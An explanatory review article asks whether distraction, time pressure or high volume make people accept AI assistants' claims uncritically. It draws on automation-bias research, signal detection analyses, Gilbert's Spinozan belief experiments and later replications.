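# Does distracted or high-volume use of AI assistants make people accept their claims uncritically?

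## What counts as uncritical acceptance, and as distracted or high-volume use?

Uncritical acceptance of AI output means treating an AI system's claims as true without making a check that was possible and worthwhile. Researchers first studied this problem before chatbots existed, in people who worked with automated aids in aviation and healthcare. Language models have made it a much wider concern, since one person can now question an assistant all day or supervise several AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) while doing something else. According to the Spinozan model in psychology, understanding a statement includes believing it, and rejecting it is a later step that takes effort, so busy people should reject fewer false statements. It is hard to determine whether busy people do accept more false AI claims, partly because the relevant studies measure quite different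 things, often under the same name.

Software developers are a good example because some now run several coding agents at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who work this way, most commonly with three sessions at a time. One returned to the first window and could not remember what instructions that agent had been given. Others found that an agent had been idle, waiting for an answer to a question they had not seen. The researchers then built a supervision tool, which they illustrate with an invented developer, Amelia, who has five tasks. According to an AI-generated analysis, two of the tasks change the same file, which surprises her because she has never worked with that file. She adopts the resulting plan and runs those two tasks one after the other. Later, one agent is still working, another has asked how to treat skipped records, and a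 third has reported that it is finished and needs her to inspect and confirm the result.

Amelia has to decide whether to believe a claim (that the two jobs touch the same file), whether to use an answer (the plan) and whether to approve an action or a piece of work (the finished component). These are separate decisions. She might doubt the analysis and use the plan anyway, because doing two jobs in sequence is little trouble. She might confirm the component without believing anything in particular about it, because automated tests will run overnight, or because another window is blinking. Acceptance here means treating a claim as true in what one says, decides or does next, whether or not one feels confident of it. Approval means letting an agent's proposed action or work go ahead, which need not involve believing any claim.

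Most experiments measure only one of the three. Asking people whether a headline is true measures belief, or at least what they are willing to say they believe. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in computational pathology, measured use, as the weight people gave to an AI's advice when they revised their own estimates. That weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. This is decent evidence that people in a hurry rely more on an AI's answer, but much weaker evidence that they believe it more, since somebody short of time may use a number they have no opinion about.

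### Bias, complacency and overreliance

Research on automation has its own, overlapping terms for these failures. Automation bias is relying on an automated aid's advice, or on its lack of a warning, instead of searching for information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The term covers two kinds of error. A developer who misses a bug because a code-review assistant flagged nothing makes an omission error, and one who applies a faulty fix the assistant proposed makes a commission error.

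Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants, so that its failures go unnoticed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. It found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The review treats the two as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both, which makes distraction a plausible cause.

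Overreliance is narrower and means following AI advice when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that it is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind. People rely on a system because they trust it, but also to save time or reduce their workload. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong, and the most experienced radiologists' share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

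Those figures establish overreliance but not uncritical acceptance, because the score depends on the outcome and doesn't measure whether the radiologists examined the image carefully. A radiologist who studies a scan for five minutes and then defers to a wrong rating has overrelied despite checking. A developer who merges a correct patch without reading it has not overrelied, but may well have been uncritical, depending on how much effort a check would have taken and what harm an error would have caused.

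### What "distracted" and "high-volume" cover

"Distracted or high-volume use" also covers several different conditions. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when the aid has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks at once, and they are at the end of a shift. These conditions tend to occur together on a real ward, but experimenters can vary them one at a time. For AI use, at least six conditions are worth separating: a second task, interruption, time pressure, the difficulty of the decision, time on task, and the number of items a person reviews.

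Dual-task experiments add a side task to the main one to raise mental load (the share of a person's limited attention and working memory that is in use). Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, had 634 people, nearly all students in Chile, hold a five-digit number in mind while judging whether headlines about COVID-19 were true. The load had some effect, since people recalled fewer digits and took longer over each headline, 8.7 seconds against 8.0. But they called 9.2% of the false headlines true under load and 8.4% without it, which is not a statistically reliable difference. The researchers warn that the headlines were easy, which left little room for an effect to show. A side task may even lower acceptance. People tend to rate a claim as truer when they have met it before, and *An ongoing secondary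 task can reduce the illusory truth effect* reports some evidence that counting the vowels in one word of the claim weakens that tendency, possibly because it disrupts how people process the claim's meaning.

People who had to remember digits could compensate by taking longer to answer, and on average they did. A deadline leaves working memory free but limits that extra time, so the null result with digits is weak evidence about the effect of deadlines. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022), accuracy at judging news headlines fell from 72.7% to 69.6% when people had six seconds for each one. Deadlines can also apply to a whole job. *Offloading Score* (2026) gave people either one hour or four to build a web application with whatever AI tools they liked. The experiment used the assumption that time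 pressure increases reliance to validate a new measure of reliance, so it is not independent evidence for that assumption.

Interruptions seem to help with some tasks and hinder others. In laboratory studies of vigilance, which began with Mackworth's in 1948, people watch for rare signals and miss more of them as the session goes on. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or even eliminate this decline. By contrast, the developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed struggled after an interruption to recover what each agent had been doing. A break may refresh someone who has been staring at a display but disrupt someone who is halfway through working out whether a piece of code is right.

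Difficulty is a property of the decision, not the surroundings. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets in which people made judgements with and without AI advice. Unaided, people classified book reviews as positive or negative with 88% accuracy, but they distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fabricated ones with only 51% accuracy, barely better than chance. Working without distractions would probably not help people much with the hotel reviews. When they accept a wrong answer on that task, they probably have not skipped a check they could have made.

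Time on task and the number of items reviewed are the hardest pair to separate because they normally rise together, so a study has to vary the pace of review to distinguish their effects. Higher volume does not always increase acceptance. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research on clinical decision support in which large numbers of recommendations produced alert fatigue and substantially reduced acceptance. It also cites a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments found AI input so burdensome to engage with that they stopped using it. One plausible reading is that tired people drift towards whichever response takes the least effort, which would mean dismissing a pop-up warning but approving an agent's request for permission. If so, findings about alerts could suggest the opposite of what happens with approvals.

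### Two ways to let more false claims through

When busy reviewers let more false claims through, they may have become readier to accept claims in general, or worse at telling true claims from false ones. The difference matters for the Spinozan prediction and for any remedy. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, can separate the two explanations, which a count of missed errors alone cannot do. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for human oversight of AI, with the system's errors as the thing to detect.

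The picture behind it, which Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, set out for vigilance research, carries over easily. Imagine that each claim gives the reviewer some sense that something is off. False claims give more of it on average, but both kinds vary, so the two distributions are bell curves that overlap. The reviewer rejects a claim whenever the feeling passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Let H be the share of false claims that the reviewer rejects and F the share of true claims that the reviewer rejects. Then:

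d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. With these definitions a higher c means a greater readiness to accept. (The sign depends on what a study counts as the signal. Headline studies usually count true headlines, and there a *negative* c means leaning towards "true".)

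Suppose a rested reviewer rejects 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. Then d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, and c is about 0.2. The examples below change one quantity at a time and assume the reviewer goes through 200 claims, of which 20 are false.

| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c | False claims accepted (of 20) | True claims rejected (of 180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 | 4 | 18 |
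| Readier to accept | 50% | 2% | 2.1 | 1.1 | 10 | 3 |
| Less sensitive | 61% | 24% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 8 | 42 |

The reviewers in both lower rows accept more false claims than the rested reviewer, but only the one in the middle row is readier to accept claims. The less sensitive reviewer accepts fewer claims overall, about 145 against the rested reviewer's 166, because so many true ones now look suspicious. Overall accuracy doesn't reliably show readiness to accept either. It falls to about 75% for the less sensitive reviewer but rises from 89% to 93% for the one who is readier to accept, since most of the claims were true. A study that reported only accuracy would make that reviewer look better, even though the number of false claims accepted rose from four to ten.

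Sensitivity and threshold can change separately in real data. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, asked 80 students to decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, in five blocks of 40 pairs with only three mismatches per block. In their first experiment, time targets of two or four seconds per pair lowered sensitivity compared with ten seconds, but did not reliably change the threshold. Over the session, sensitivity held roughly steady while people became readier to say "same person". From the first block to the last, the share of mismatches they caught fell from 74% to 53%, and the share of matches they got right rose from 66% to 81%. By the last block they had both worked longer and seen more faces, so we cannot tell which was responsible. The students also knew that mismatches would be less common than matches,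 so some drift towards "same" seems fairly sensible. Sultan and colleagues found the same pattern for deadlines with headlines, where the six-second limit reduced discrimination but did not change response bias.

AI advice can move the threshold even without time pressure. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Those who saw AI recommendations, which were right 70% of the time, needed less evidence to say "present" than people working without AI. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed detectably between the groups, so the usual measures would not have shown the change.

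People don't necessarily start out too ready to accept what an AI tells them. Berger and colleagues estimate that people whose own judgement conflicted with the AI's adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. The formulas above give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about −0.6 for those rates, which means that these people were very poor at telling right answers from wrong ones and markedly reluctant to accept either. However, they had a view of their own to defend, which somebody asking an assistant about an unfamiliar subject often lacks.

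The method has two limits that matter particularly for AI use. It assumes that both curves have the same spread, which yes-or-no answers cannot test, and it needs some wrongly rejected true claims. If reviewers almost never reject true claims, a drop in detections could come from a shifted threshold or from lower sensitivity, and the data cannot show which. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain the same problem in vigilance tasks. Partly for this reason, vigilance researchers still disagree about what causes their central finding, the decline in detections over time. Some early experiments pointed to a shifting threshold and others to falling sensitivity. One proposal was that slow streams of events shift the threshold and fast streams cause more loss of sensitivity, but Klein and Feltmate report that critics have recently challenged the evidence for sensitivity losses.

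They also stress that the observer may have stopped attending, which fits neither description. If the rested reviewer accepts 40% of claims without reading them and judges the rest exactly as before, H drops to 48% and F to 6%, and the formulas give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.8. The reviewer then appears both less sensitive and readier to accept, but is applying the same judgement to fewer claims. This may be the most likely failure for someone running three agents, and only a record of what the person opened and read would reveal it.

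The first question is whether load or volume raises the share of false claims that people accept. If it does, the second is whether this happens because people have become more willing to accept claims, can no longer tell false claims from true ones, or have stopped checking them.

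## Does understanding a statement mean believing it first?

The best-known reason to expect busy people to accept more falsehoods comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. In the early 1990s, he and his colleagues ran a series of experiments to test a disagreement between two seventeenth-century philosophers. René Descartes thought that people can understand an idea first and decide afterwards whether it is true. Baruch Spinoza thought that understanding an idea includes believing it, and that people can only reject it afterwards. If Spinoza was right, distracted readers go on believing claims they had no time to assess, rather than staying undecided about them.

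### The two models

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, illustrate the difference with a library of a few million books, nearly all nonfiction. The librarians could put a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on everything else, so an untagged book would be one that nobody had read yet. Tagging only the novels would be far less work, but a new novel would look just like nonfiction until somebody read it.

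The Cartesian model works like the library with two colours. A person understands a statement without attaching any truth value to it, then assesses it, and then marks it as true or as false. Both marks come out of the same process and take the same kind of effort. In the Spinozan model there is only one mark. To understand a statement is already to represent it as true. If the person goes on to assess it and finds it false, they have to mark it as false, which takes effort, but if they find it true then nothing needs to change. A claim that somebody has checked and a claim that they have merely read therefore look the same to them later. (The names are loose. Mandelbaum (2013), in *Thinking is Believing*, mentions a historian of philosophy who reads Descartes as holding something close to the Spinozan view.)

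Given enough time, people would end up with the same beliefs on either model, so asking them what they believe cannot show which model is right. Gilbert and colleagues decided to interrupt people after they had understood a statement but before they had marked it. On the Cartesian model, the interruption should leave people without a verdict, equally often for true and false statements. On the Spinozan model, true statements need no mark, so interruption should not affect them, but false statements should keep their original status as true. The Spinozan model therefore predicts that interruption will make people mistake false statements for true ones, but not the reverse.

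### Invented words, false smiles and glarks

In the main test of this prediction, 35 students at the University of Texas thought they were learning Hopi vocabulary. Sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor" appeared on a screen for eight seconds each. The Hopi words were made up, so students couldn't judge the sentences from what they already knew. After a pause, the word "true" or "false" usually appeared for three seconds. On four of the twelve trials that counted, two with each label, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after the label appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end, students answered a question about each sentence from those twelve trials ("Is a twyrin a doctor?"). They could answer that the sentence was true, that it was false, that they had received no information about it, or that they had never seen it.

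| Label shown | Interrupted | Correct | Opposite answer | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | No | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| True | Yes | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| False | No | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| False | Yes | 35% | 33% | 32% |

(The last column is what remains of 100% after the correct and opposite answers, the two rates that Gilbert and colleagues report.)

Interruption lowered the students' accuracy on false statements by twenty percentage points but did not lower it on true ones, which is hard to reconcile with the Cartesian model. The statistical evidence for that asymmetry is reasonable (p = 0.028). The evidence is weaker for the error that the theory is about, calling a false statement true. Interruption raised the rate of that error from 21% to 33%, which just misses the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.067). Each student answered only two questions about interrupted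 false statements, about 70 answers in total, so the rise amounts to roughly eight answers. Students were also slightly slower to press the button after "false" than after "true" (577 milliseconds against 537), as expected if "false" sets off extra mental work, but that difference also narrowly misses the threshold.

If we count the answer "false" as a rejection, the formulas for sensitivity and response bias give a d′ that falls from about 0.9 to 0.6 under interruption and a c that rises from about 0.3 to 0.7. This calculation is rough because the students had four possible answers, not two. But it suggests that interruption made them both worse at telling true from false and readier to say "true". Their greater readiness to say "true" has a much more mundane explanation than Spinoza's. Perhaps the tone made some students forget some of the labels, and they tended to guess "true" when they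 did. Those guesses would be right for the true statements and wrong for the false ones, which would produce much the same table.

Gilbert and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave two replies. First, their test included sentences the students had never seen. When students wrongly thought they recognised one, they called it false (8%) more often than true (3%), so they had no general habit of guessing "true". Second, students answered no more slowly about interrupted items, although people who are guessing might be expected to slow down. When students called a false statement true, they took 3.4 seconds if the tone had interrupted them and 4.0 seconds if it had not.

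I don't find either reply conclusive.

A student who has forgotten whether "A twyrin is a doctor" was labeled true or false may still remember seeing "twyrin" and "doctor" together. That familiarity could lead them to answer "true" more quickly than they would for a new sentence.

In a second experiment, 20 women, 18 of whom were included in the analysis, watched clips of smiling men, each labelled as really happy or only pretending. Interruption left their memory for sincere smiles about the same (60% correct without it, 65% with it), but memory for false smiles fell from 65% to 35%. Guessing between the two answers would give about 50%, so the women were leaning towards "sincere". But a smile is some evidence of happiness, so a woman who had forgotten the label would have had a reason to choose that answer.

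The label sometimes came before the face, which made no detectable difference. Gilbert and colleagues take this as a sign that people cannot treat "false" as the default, even when they know what is coming. But each woman saw only one interrupted false smile with the label in advance, giving 18 answers in all, so the comparison could easily have missed a sizeable benefit from the warning.

The third experiment had no interruptions. Thirty students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then judged whether sentences about it were true. They had speed-read some of these sentences about ten seconds earlier, with instructions not to judge them. Speed-reading a sentence first made them more likely to call it true, which raised their accuracy on true sentences from 91.6% to 95.9% and lowered it on false ones from 83.1% to 75.5%.

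That looks a lot like the known tendency of people to rate a claim as truer the second time they see it, which can happen even if they didn't believe it the first time. Gilbert and colleagues argue that exposure alone cannot be the cause, because students who had *judged* a false sentence when they first saw it did not get worse. However, those students could also remember their earlier answer, and that memory may have outweighed any effect of familiarity.

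### From memory to decisions

*You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) tested whether false information also affects decisions that matter more than whether a twyrin is a doctor. In two of its experiments, people read about a criminal defendant, some of them under mental load, and then recommended a sentence. According to Yudkowsky's essay about this research, *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* (2007), crime reports crawled across a screen, and the colour of the text showed which statements were true and which were false. The false statements made the crime sound worse in some reports and excused it in others. Strings of digits also crossed the screen, and the readers under mental load had to watch for a 5. Readers could recommend a prison term of 0 to 20 years.

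Yudkowsky reports that busy readers recommended an average of 11.15 years in prison when the false statements made the crime worse and 5.83 years when they excused it. Readers who could ignore the digits recommended 7.03 and 6.03 years. The gap was therefore over five years among busy readers and one year among the others, although everyone had the means to recognise the statements as false.

Cognitive load added about four years to prison sentences when the falsehoods were damning, but took off only about two months when they were excuses. The Spinozan model predicts a shift in both directions. Excuses may carry less weight in sentencing than aggravating details do, so load would have had less room to reduce the sentences.

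The more serious problem is that the busy readers were searching for digits while they read, so some may never have noticed the colour of a given sentence. They would then have treated it as true because most statements in a crime report are true, not because they had first believed it and then failed to correct that belief. This is less of a problem for the Hopi experiment, because the tone came after the label appeared, though only three-quarters of a second after.

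In their third experiment, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone replaced the second task with time pressure. People read false information about a college student and rated how much they liked the student, and the false information influenced the ratings of hurried readers. This rules out the digit search as the entire cause of the effect. Time pressure is also closer to the experience of working to a deadline. But hurry, like distraction, can make a reader miss a label marking information as false.

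The 1990 experiments mostly recorded what people remembered about a truth label at the end of a session, and the 1993 experiments recorded judgements of a person, so neither observed a belief forming at the moment of reading. The sentencing results are good evidence that people *used* false information, which may be the more important finding for practical purposes, but people can use information without believing it. A lurid detail could leave someone with a worse impression of the defendant even if they know it is false.

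### Why belief might come first

Gilbert also supports the Spinozan model with an analogy to perception, both in the 1990 paper and in a 1991 article, *How Mental Systems Believe*. A driver who sees a dachshund lying in the road swerves without first deciding whether to believe it is there. Drivers on a desert highway believe there is a pool of oil ahead before they realise that it is a mirage. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that the ability to understand statements may have evolved from perception and kept this automatic belief, so that hearing about a charging rhinoceros produces belief much as seeing one does. This would also save effort if most of what people hear is true, because they would need to mark only the false statements.

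This makes the model plausible, but it isn't evidence that the mind works this way, and the analogy is weaker than it seems. One of the 1990 paper's examples is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal and the viewer has to reject the appearance. But a person who has measured the lines still sees them as unequal without believing that they are. So even in perception, how things appear can differ from what a person believes, which is roughly what the Cartesian model requires.

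The philosopher Mandelbaum goes further than the experiments, arguing that people cannot consider any statement without believing it, whether they read it, hear it or make it up themselves. The obvious objection is that anyone can consider "dogs are made out of paper" and be sure they never believed it. His answer depends on defining a belief as a state that comes in degrees, serves as a premise in reasoning and combines with desires to produce behaviour. He thinks people are poor at detecting such states by introspection and mostly infer them from what they have done. He also separates *accepting* a statement, which in his usage happens automatically, from *endorsing* it, which is a conscious decision. Someone could then accept that dogs are made out of paper, reject it an instant later, and never endorse it.

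Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend this notion of belief, on which to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation. Their opponents identify belief with a broad pattern of dispositions to act, speak and react as if something were true, so they would have little reason to call a state that lasts for an instant a belief. The dispute is therefore partly about the word "belief". It is also about behaviour, since Mandelbaum thinks that merely considering a statement raises confidence in it to roughly the level at which people would act on it. The Hopi experiment does not test this strong claim.

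On a weaker reading of Gilbert's results, people trust what they are told as a rule of thumb, because it is usually true. Mandelbaum considers this the most natural interpretation of Gilbert's own position but rejects it, arguing that people can usually drop a rule of thumb when they learn that it doesn't apply. He cites an experiment in which Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fakes and gave them invented scores. Even after the researchers admitted that the scores were fictitious, people with high scores still thought they were better than average at the task. Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff told people before the task that the scores would be fictitious, and the scores still influenced people's opinions of their own ability.

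This is fairly good evidence that information can still affect people who know it is false, even when they are not under cognitive load. But somebody who sees "24 out of 25" while sorting the notes may think of reasons they would be good at it, and can go on believing those reasons after learning that the score was invented. Which account is right affects how warnings could work. If trust is a rule of thumb, telling people that an assistant is often wrong could make them less trusting from the start. If it is a reflex, a warning can only prompt them to reject claims after believing them, which takes attention that busy people lack.

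Mandelbaum's defence of the model against a conflicting result creates a problem for his own evidence. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov found that the asymmetry disappeared for statements that are informative when false, such as "this person owns a television". Mandelbaum replies that learning someone has no television is surprising, so people think about it for longer and remember the label better. He may be right, but if the memorability of a label can explain that result without reference to belief, it might also explain the Hopi results.

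Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, propose that besides the automatic step, people have a separate system for rejecting claims, which checks whether a claim is plausible, whether its source is reliable and whether it fits with what they already believe. On their account, this system needs attention and does not work under mental load. Even at other times, people use it mainly when they expect an attack on views they care about. If they are right, people would tend to accept a dull technical claim from an AI assistant without checking it.

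Opponents of Porot and Mandelbaum, notably Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, hold that people evolved to be vigilant about what others tell them, because communication would not have been worth the risk otherwise. Porot and Mandelbaum reply that the rejection system could produce this vigilance, which would make it compatible with automatic belief. They also concede that people who expect to be misled can reject claims quickly. This fits poorly with the strong conclusion from the faces experiment, that forewarning does not help, and it leaves open how a habitually suspicious user would behave under cognitive load.

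### Falsehoods without a label

In the vocabulary, faces and sentencing experiments, the experimenter told people what was false, so they only had to notice the label and remember it. An AI assistant's false claims come with no label. Suppose a developer reads that a certain function is safe to call from several threads at once, while an agent in another window waits for her permission to continue. To reject the claim, she has to suspect it and then recall or look up something that contradicts it. Distraction could prevent any of these steps, but we can learn little from the experiments with labels about how often it would.

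The choice between the two models may not matter much in her case. If she never assesses the claim, she believes it on the Spinozan model and is undecided on the Cartesian one. But an undecided developer with no other answer available may well write her code as if the function were safe. Distraction could therefore increase acceptance even if Descartes was right about belief.

The glark experiment is a closer match, because the students had to use what they had learned to recognise false sentences. It suggests that skimming a false claim can make people somewhat worse at spotting it moments later, even when they know enough to do so. But the students had studied every fact three times, and few people are that well prepared to judge what an assistant tells them.

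The experiments with labels are closer to what happens when someone corrects an AI's claim. The assistant may withdraw it, or a colleague may flag it as wrong, just as the user turns to something else. Porot and Mandelbaum cite a study by Brashier and colleagues in which fact-checking labels worked better after a headline than alongside it. They explain that reading the headline takes up attention, which leaves less for the label. On that account, a correction would help most after users finish reading the claim and before they move on to another task.

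## Have the findings on belief under mental load held up?

The pattern that Gilbert and colleagues reported has held up better than their explanation of it. Researchers in Germany and Canada have distracted people who were learning whether unfamiliar statements were true. As in 1990, distraction made people more likely to remember false statements as true, with no matching rise in remembering true statements as false. But the pattern disappears with some kinds of statement, and in one experiment it disappeared when people could answer that they were unsure. There appears to be no preregistered replication of the 1990 Hopi experiment, in which researchers would commit to their analysis before collecting data. The existing studies are few and fairly small, and each changes the materials, the distraction or the questions, so a different result can usually have more than one cause.

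### The Hopi experiment again

Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2019), in *More evidence against the Spinozan model*, came closest to repeating the original study. They asked 86 University of Mannheim students to imagine meeting a tribe called the Hopi while travelling and to learn some of its words by reading sentences, mostly taken from the 1990 study and a similar set. After each sentence, the word "true", "false" or "uncertain" appeared for three seconds. Half of the students also saw a picture of a mobile phone three-quarters of a second later, and had to press one key if their mother was calling and another if a friend was.

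Interruption lowered the students' accuracy on false statements from 46% to 36% and left their accuracy on true ones unchanged at 54%. This is the same pattern as in the 1990 result, in a sample more than twice as large, but the effect on false statements was not reliably different from the effect on true ones.

Taken at face value, the scores favour Spinoza. The trouble is that a score mixes memory with guessing. Suppose a student remembers a label with probability m and otherwise guesses, choosing "true" with probability g. Then, leaving out the "uncertain" label for simplicity:

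correct on true statements = m + (1 − m)g

correct on false statements = m + (1 − m)(1 − g)

Suppose an undistracted student remembers half of the labels and guesses "true" or "false" equally often for the rest, scoring 75% on both kinds of statement. Distraction then cuts memory to 30% for both labels, and the student now guesses "true" 70% of the time. The score on true statements rises to 79%, while the score on false ones drops to 51%. Anyone looking only at the scores would conclude that the student still remembered the "true" labels but had forgotten many of the "false" ones, although distraction affected memory for both equally. Distraction can have uneven effects on the scores even if the guessing habit doesn't change. If the student guesses "true" 70% of the time with or without distraction, the same loss of memory lowers the score by 6 points on true statements and 14 on false ones,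 because most guesses about forgotten "true" labels are correct.

Nadarevic and Erdfelder separated memory from guessing with a statistical model of this kind, extended to three labels and to sentences that students failed to recognise. The model estimates how students guess when they remember nothing, based on how often they wrongly answer "true" about a statement marked "uncertain" or a sentence they never saw. The researchers applied the same model to a second experiment, in which 65 students learned trivia for an imaginary quiz show ("Manama is the capital of Bahrain").

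| Material | Label | Correct answers, without → with interruption | Estimated memory for the label, without → with interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopi words | True | 54% → 54% | 42% → 25% |
| Hopi words | False | 46% → 36% | 23% → 19% |
| Trivia | True | 85% → 77% | 83% → 72% |
| Trivia | False | 89% → 77% | 87% → 70% |

With trivia, interruption impaired memory for both "true" and "false" labels. With Hopi words, the only statistically reliable loss was for "true" labels, the opposite of what the Spinozan model predicts. In both experiments, the interrupted students guessed "true" more often, 38% of the time versus 30% for Hopi words, and 23% versus 13% for trivia.

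The trivia result is more convincing than the Hopi result because it doesn't depend on the model; the raw scores fell for both labels. The model makes the strong assumption that students either remember a label or know nothing about it, and it only narrowly passed the test of fit in both experiments. Memory for "false" Hopi labels was also so poor without interruption that interruption couldn't lower it much further.

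Automatic belief, as Spinoza described it, could also explain the rise in "true" guesses about the Hopi words, but it doesn't explain the trivia results. If true statements need no mark in memory, interruption should not have lowered the students' scores on true trivia.

Nadarevic and Erdfelder conclude that people mark statements in memory as true or false depending on which labels are useful to them. For example, only a correct translation teaches someone a Hopi word, but a quiz contestant also benefits from knowing which answers are wrong. This account is closer to the Cartesian model than to the Spinozan one, but it doesn't fit the Cartesian model exactly, because that model has people marking both true and false statements whenever they have the capacity. The explanation was proposed after the fact, and nobody seems to have tested it by changing how useful the labels are while keeping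 the sentences the same.

The same two researchers had reached a similar view in 2013 without distracting participants. *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief* (Peters, 2017) describes how students read statements from three invented people: Hans, who was always right; Paul, who was always wrong; and Fritz, who was right half the time. Students who knew this beforehand remembered equally well which statements came from Hans and which from Paul, but were much worse at remembering which came from Fritz. If people marked only falsehoods, they should have been better at remembering the source only for Paul's statements.

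### When people can answer "unsure"

If guessing produces the bias, the bias should disappear when people don't have to guess. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, tested this with a version of the 1990 experiment on smiles. About 80 Canadian students watched silent eight-second clips of people talking about somebody they had supposedly met on holiday. The word "Truth" or "Lie" appeared after each clip, and on some trials students had to press a key when a tone sounded while the word was on screen. Later they saw a still picture of each speaker and had to recall the label. Half of them could answer only "truth" or "lie", and the rest could also say they were unsure.

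Students who had to choose between "truth" and "lie" said "truth" 56% of the time after an interruption and 47% of the time without one. For students who could also answer "unsure", the figures were 51% and 48% with the "unsure" answers left out, which is not a reliable difference. The extra option reduced the number of "truth" answers but not the number of "lie" answers, as expected if some of the "truth" answers had been guesses.

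Street and Kingstone propose an "informed Cartesian account", in which distraction leaves people undecided. If they have to answer anyway, they guess from what they know about the situation. Most people tell the truth most of the time, so the best guess is usually "true". People who expect lies should guess "false" instead, and as evidence the researchers cite the tendency of police officers to judge suspects' statements as lies. In the Spinozan account, by contrast, the bias toward belief is built into the mind and should not depend on the situation.

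In an earlier study by Street and Richardson (2015), which Street and Kingstone summarise, people had to start judging whether a speaker was lying as soon as a recording began, and update their answer as it went on. They leaned towards "truth" early and less so later, which fits the idea that belief comes first. But the early lean also disappeared when they could say "unsure".

The original Hopi experiment offered two answers besides "true" and "false", but neither meant "I forget". A student who remembered that a label had appeared, but not which one, would have been wrong to pick either of them, and so in practice had to choose between "true" and "false". The Mannheim experiments have the same drawback, because their "uncertain" answer was the name of a label, not a way to say that the label had been forgotten.

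Porot and Mandelbaum reply that such arguments usually compare Gilbert's results with studies that put nobody under mental load. This is a fair complaint about Street and Richardson's study, and about Hans, Fritz and Paul. It doesn't apply to the trivia experiment or to the experiment with the silent clips, which used Gilbert's tone and timing. Porot and Mandelbaum also cite an unpublished study by Asp, in which people's skin conductance was different when they misremembered a false sentence as true than when they made the opposite error or answered correctly. If the result holds up, guessing alone may not explain the errors. But a different bodily response to an error doesn't by itself show that the person believed the sentence.

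A defender of the Spinozan model could also reply that people who answer "unsure" believe the statement unconsciously. Street and Kingstone answer that Gilbert's own evidence consists of deliberate answers too, so anyone who dismisses such answers has to give up the evidence for the model as well as the evidence against it. This seems right, and it leaves automatic belief possible but with little support.

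This experiment has weaknesses too, since students used the "unsure" option for only 10% of their answers and each answered questions about only eight interrupted clips. The three-point rise could be a smaller version of the nine-point effect rather than no effect. The difference between the two groups was statistically reliable (p = 0.019), but it is a single result from a modest sample. An exact repeat with several hundred people would be more useful than further argument.

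### Does load reveal belief or cause it?

Even if distracted people really do believe the false statements and aren't just guessing, Peters points out that this would not show that belief comes first. Gilbert reasoned that a system under stress puts out whatever its earliest stage has already produced, so if distracted people believe a claim, they must have believed it before the distraction began. But a reader could also be neutral about a claim until the distraction arrives and then accept it because of the distraction. The answers at the end of the experiment would be the same in either case.

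Gilbert could appeal to experiments without a second task, such as the one in which students speed-read facts about the glark. Peters replies that those students were hurrying, which is also a form of load. The same goes for the people who went on believing their invented scores at sorting suicide notes. Mandelbaum himself, writing with Neil Levy, attributed this to the fast pace, which he said left them without the mental energy to override the feedback.

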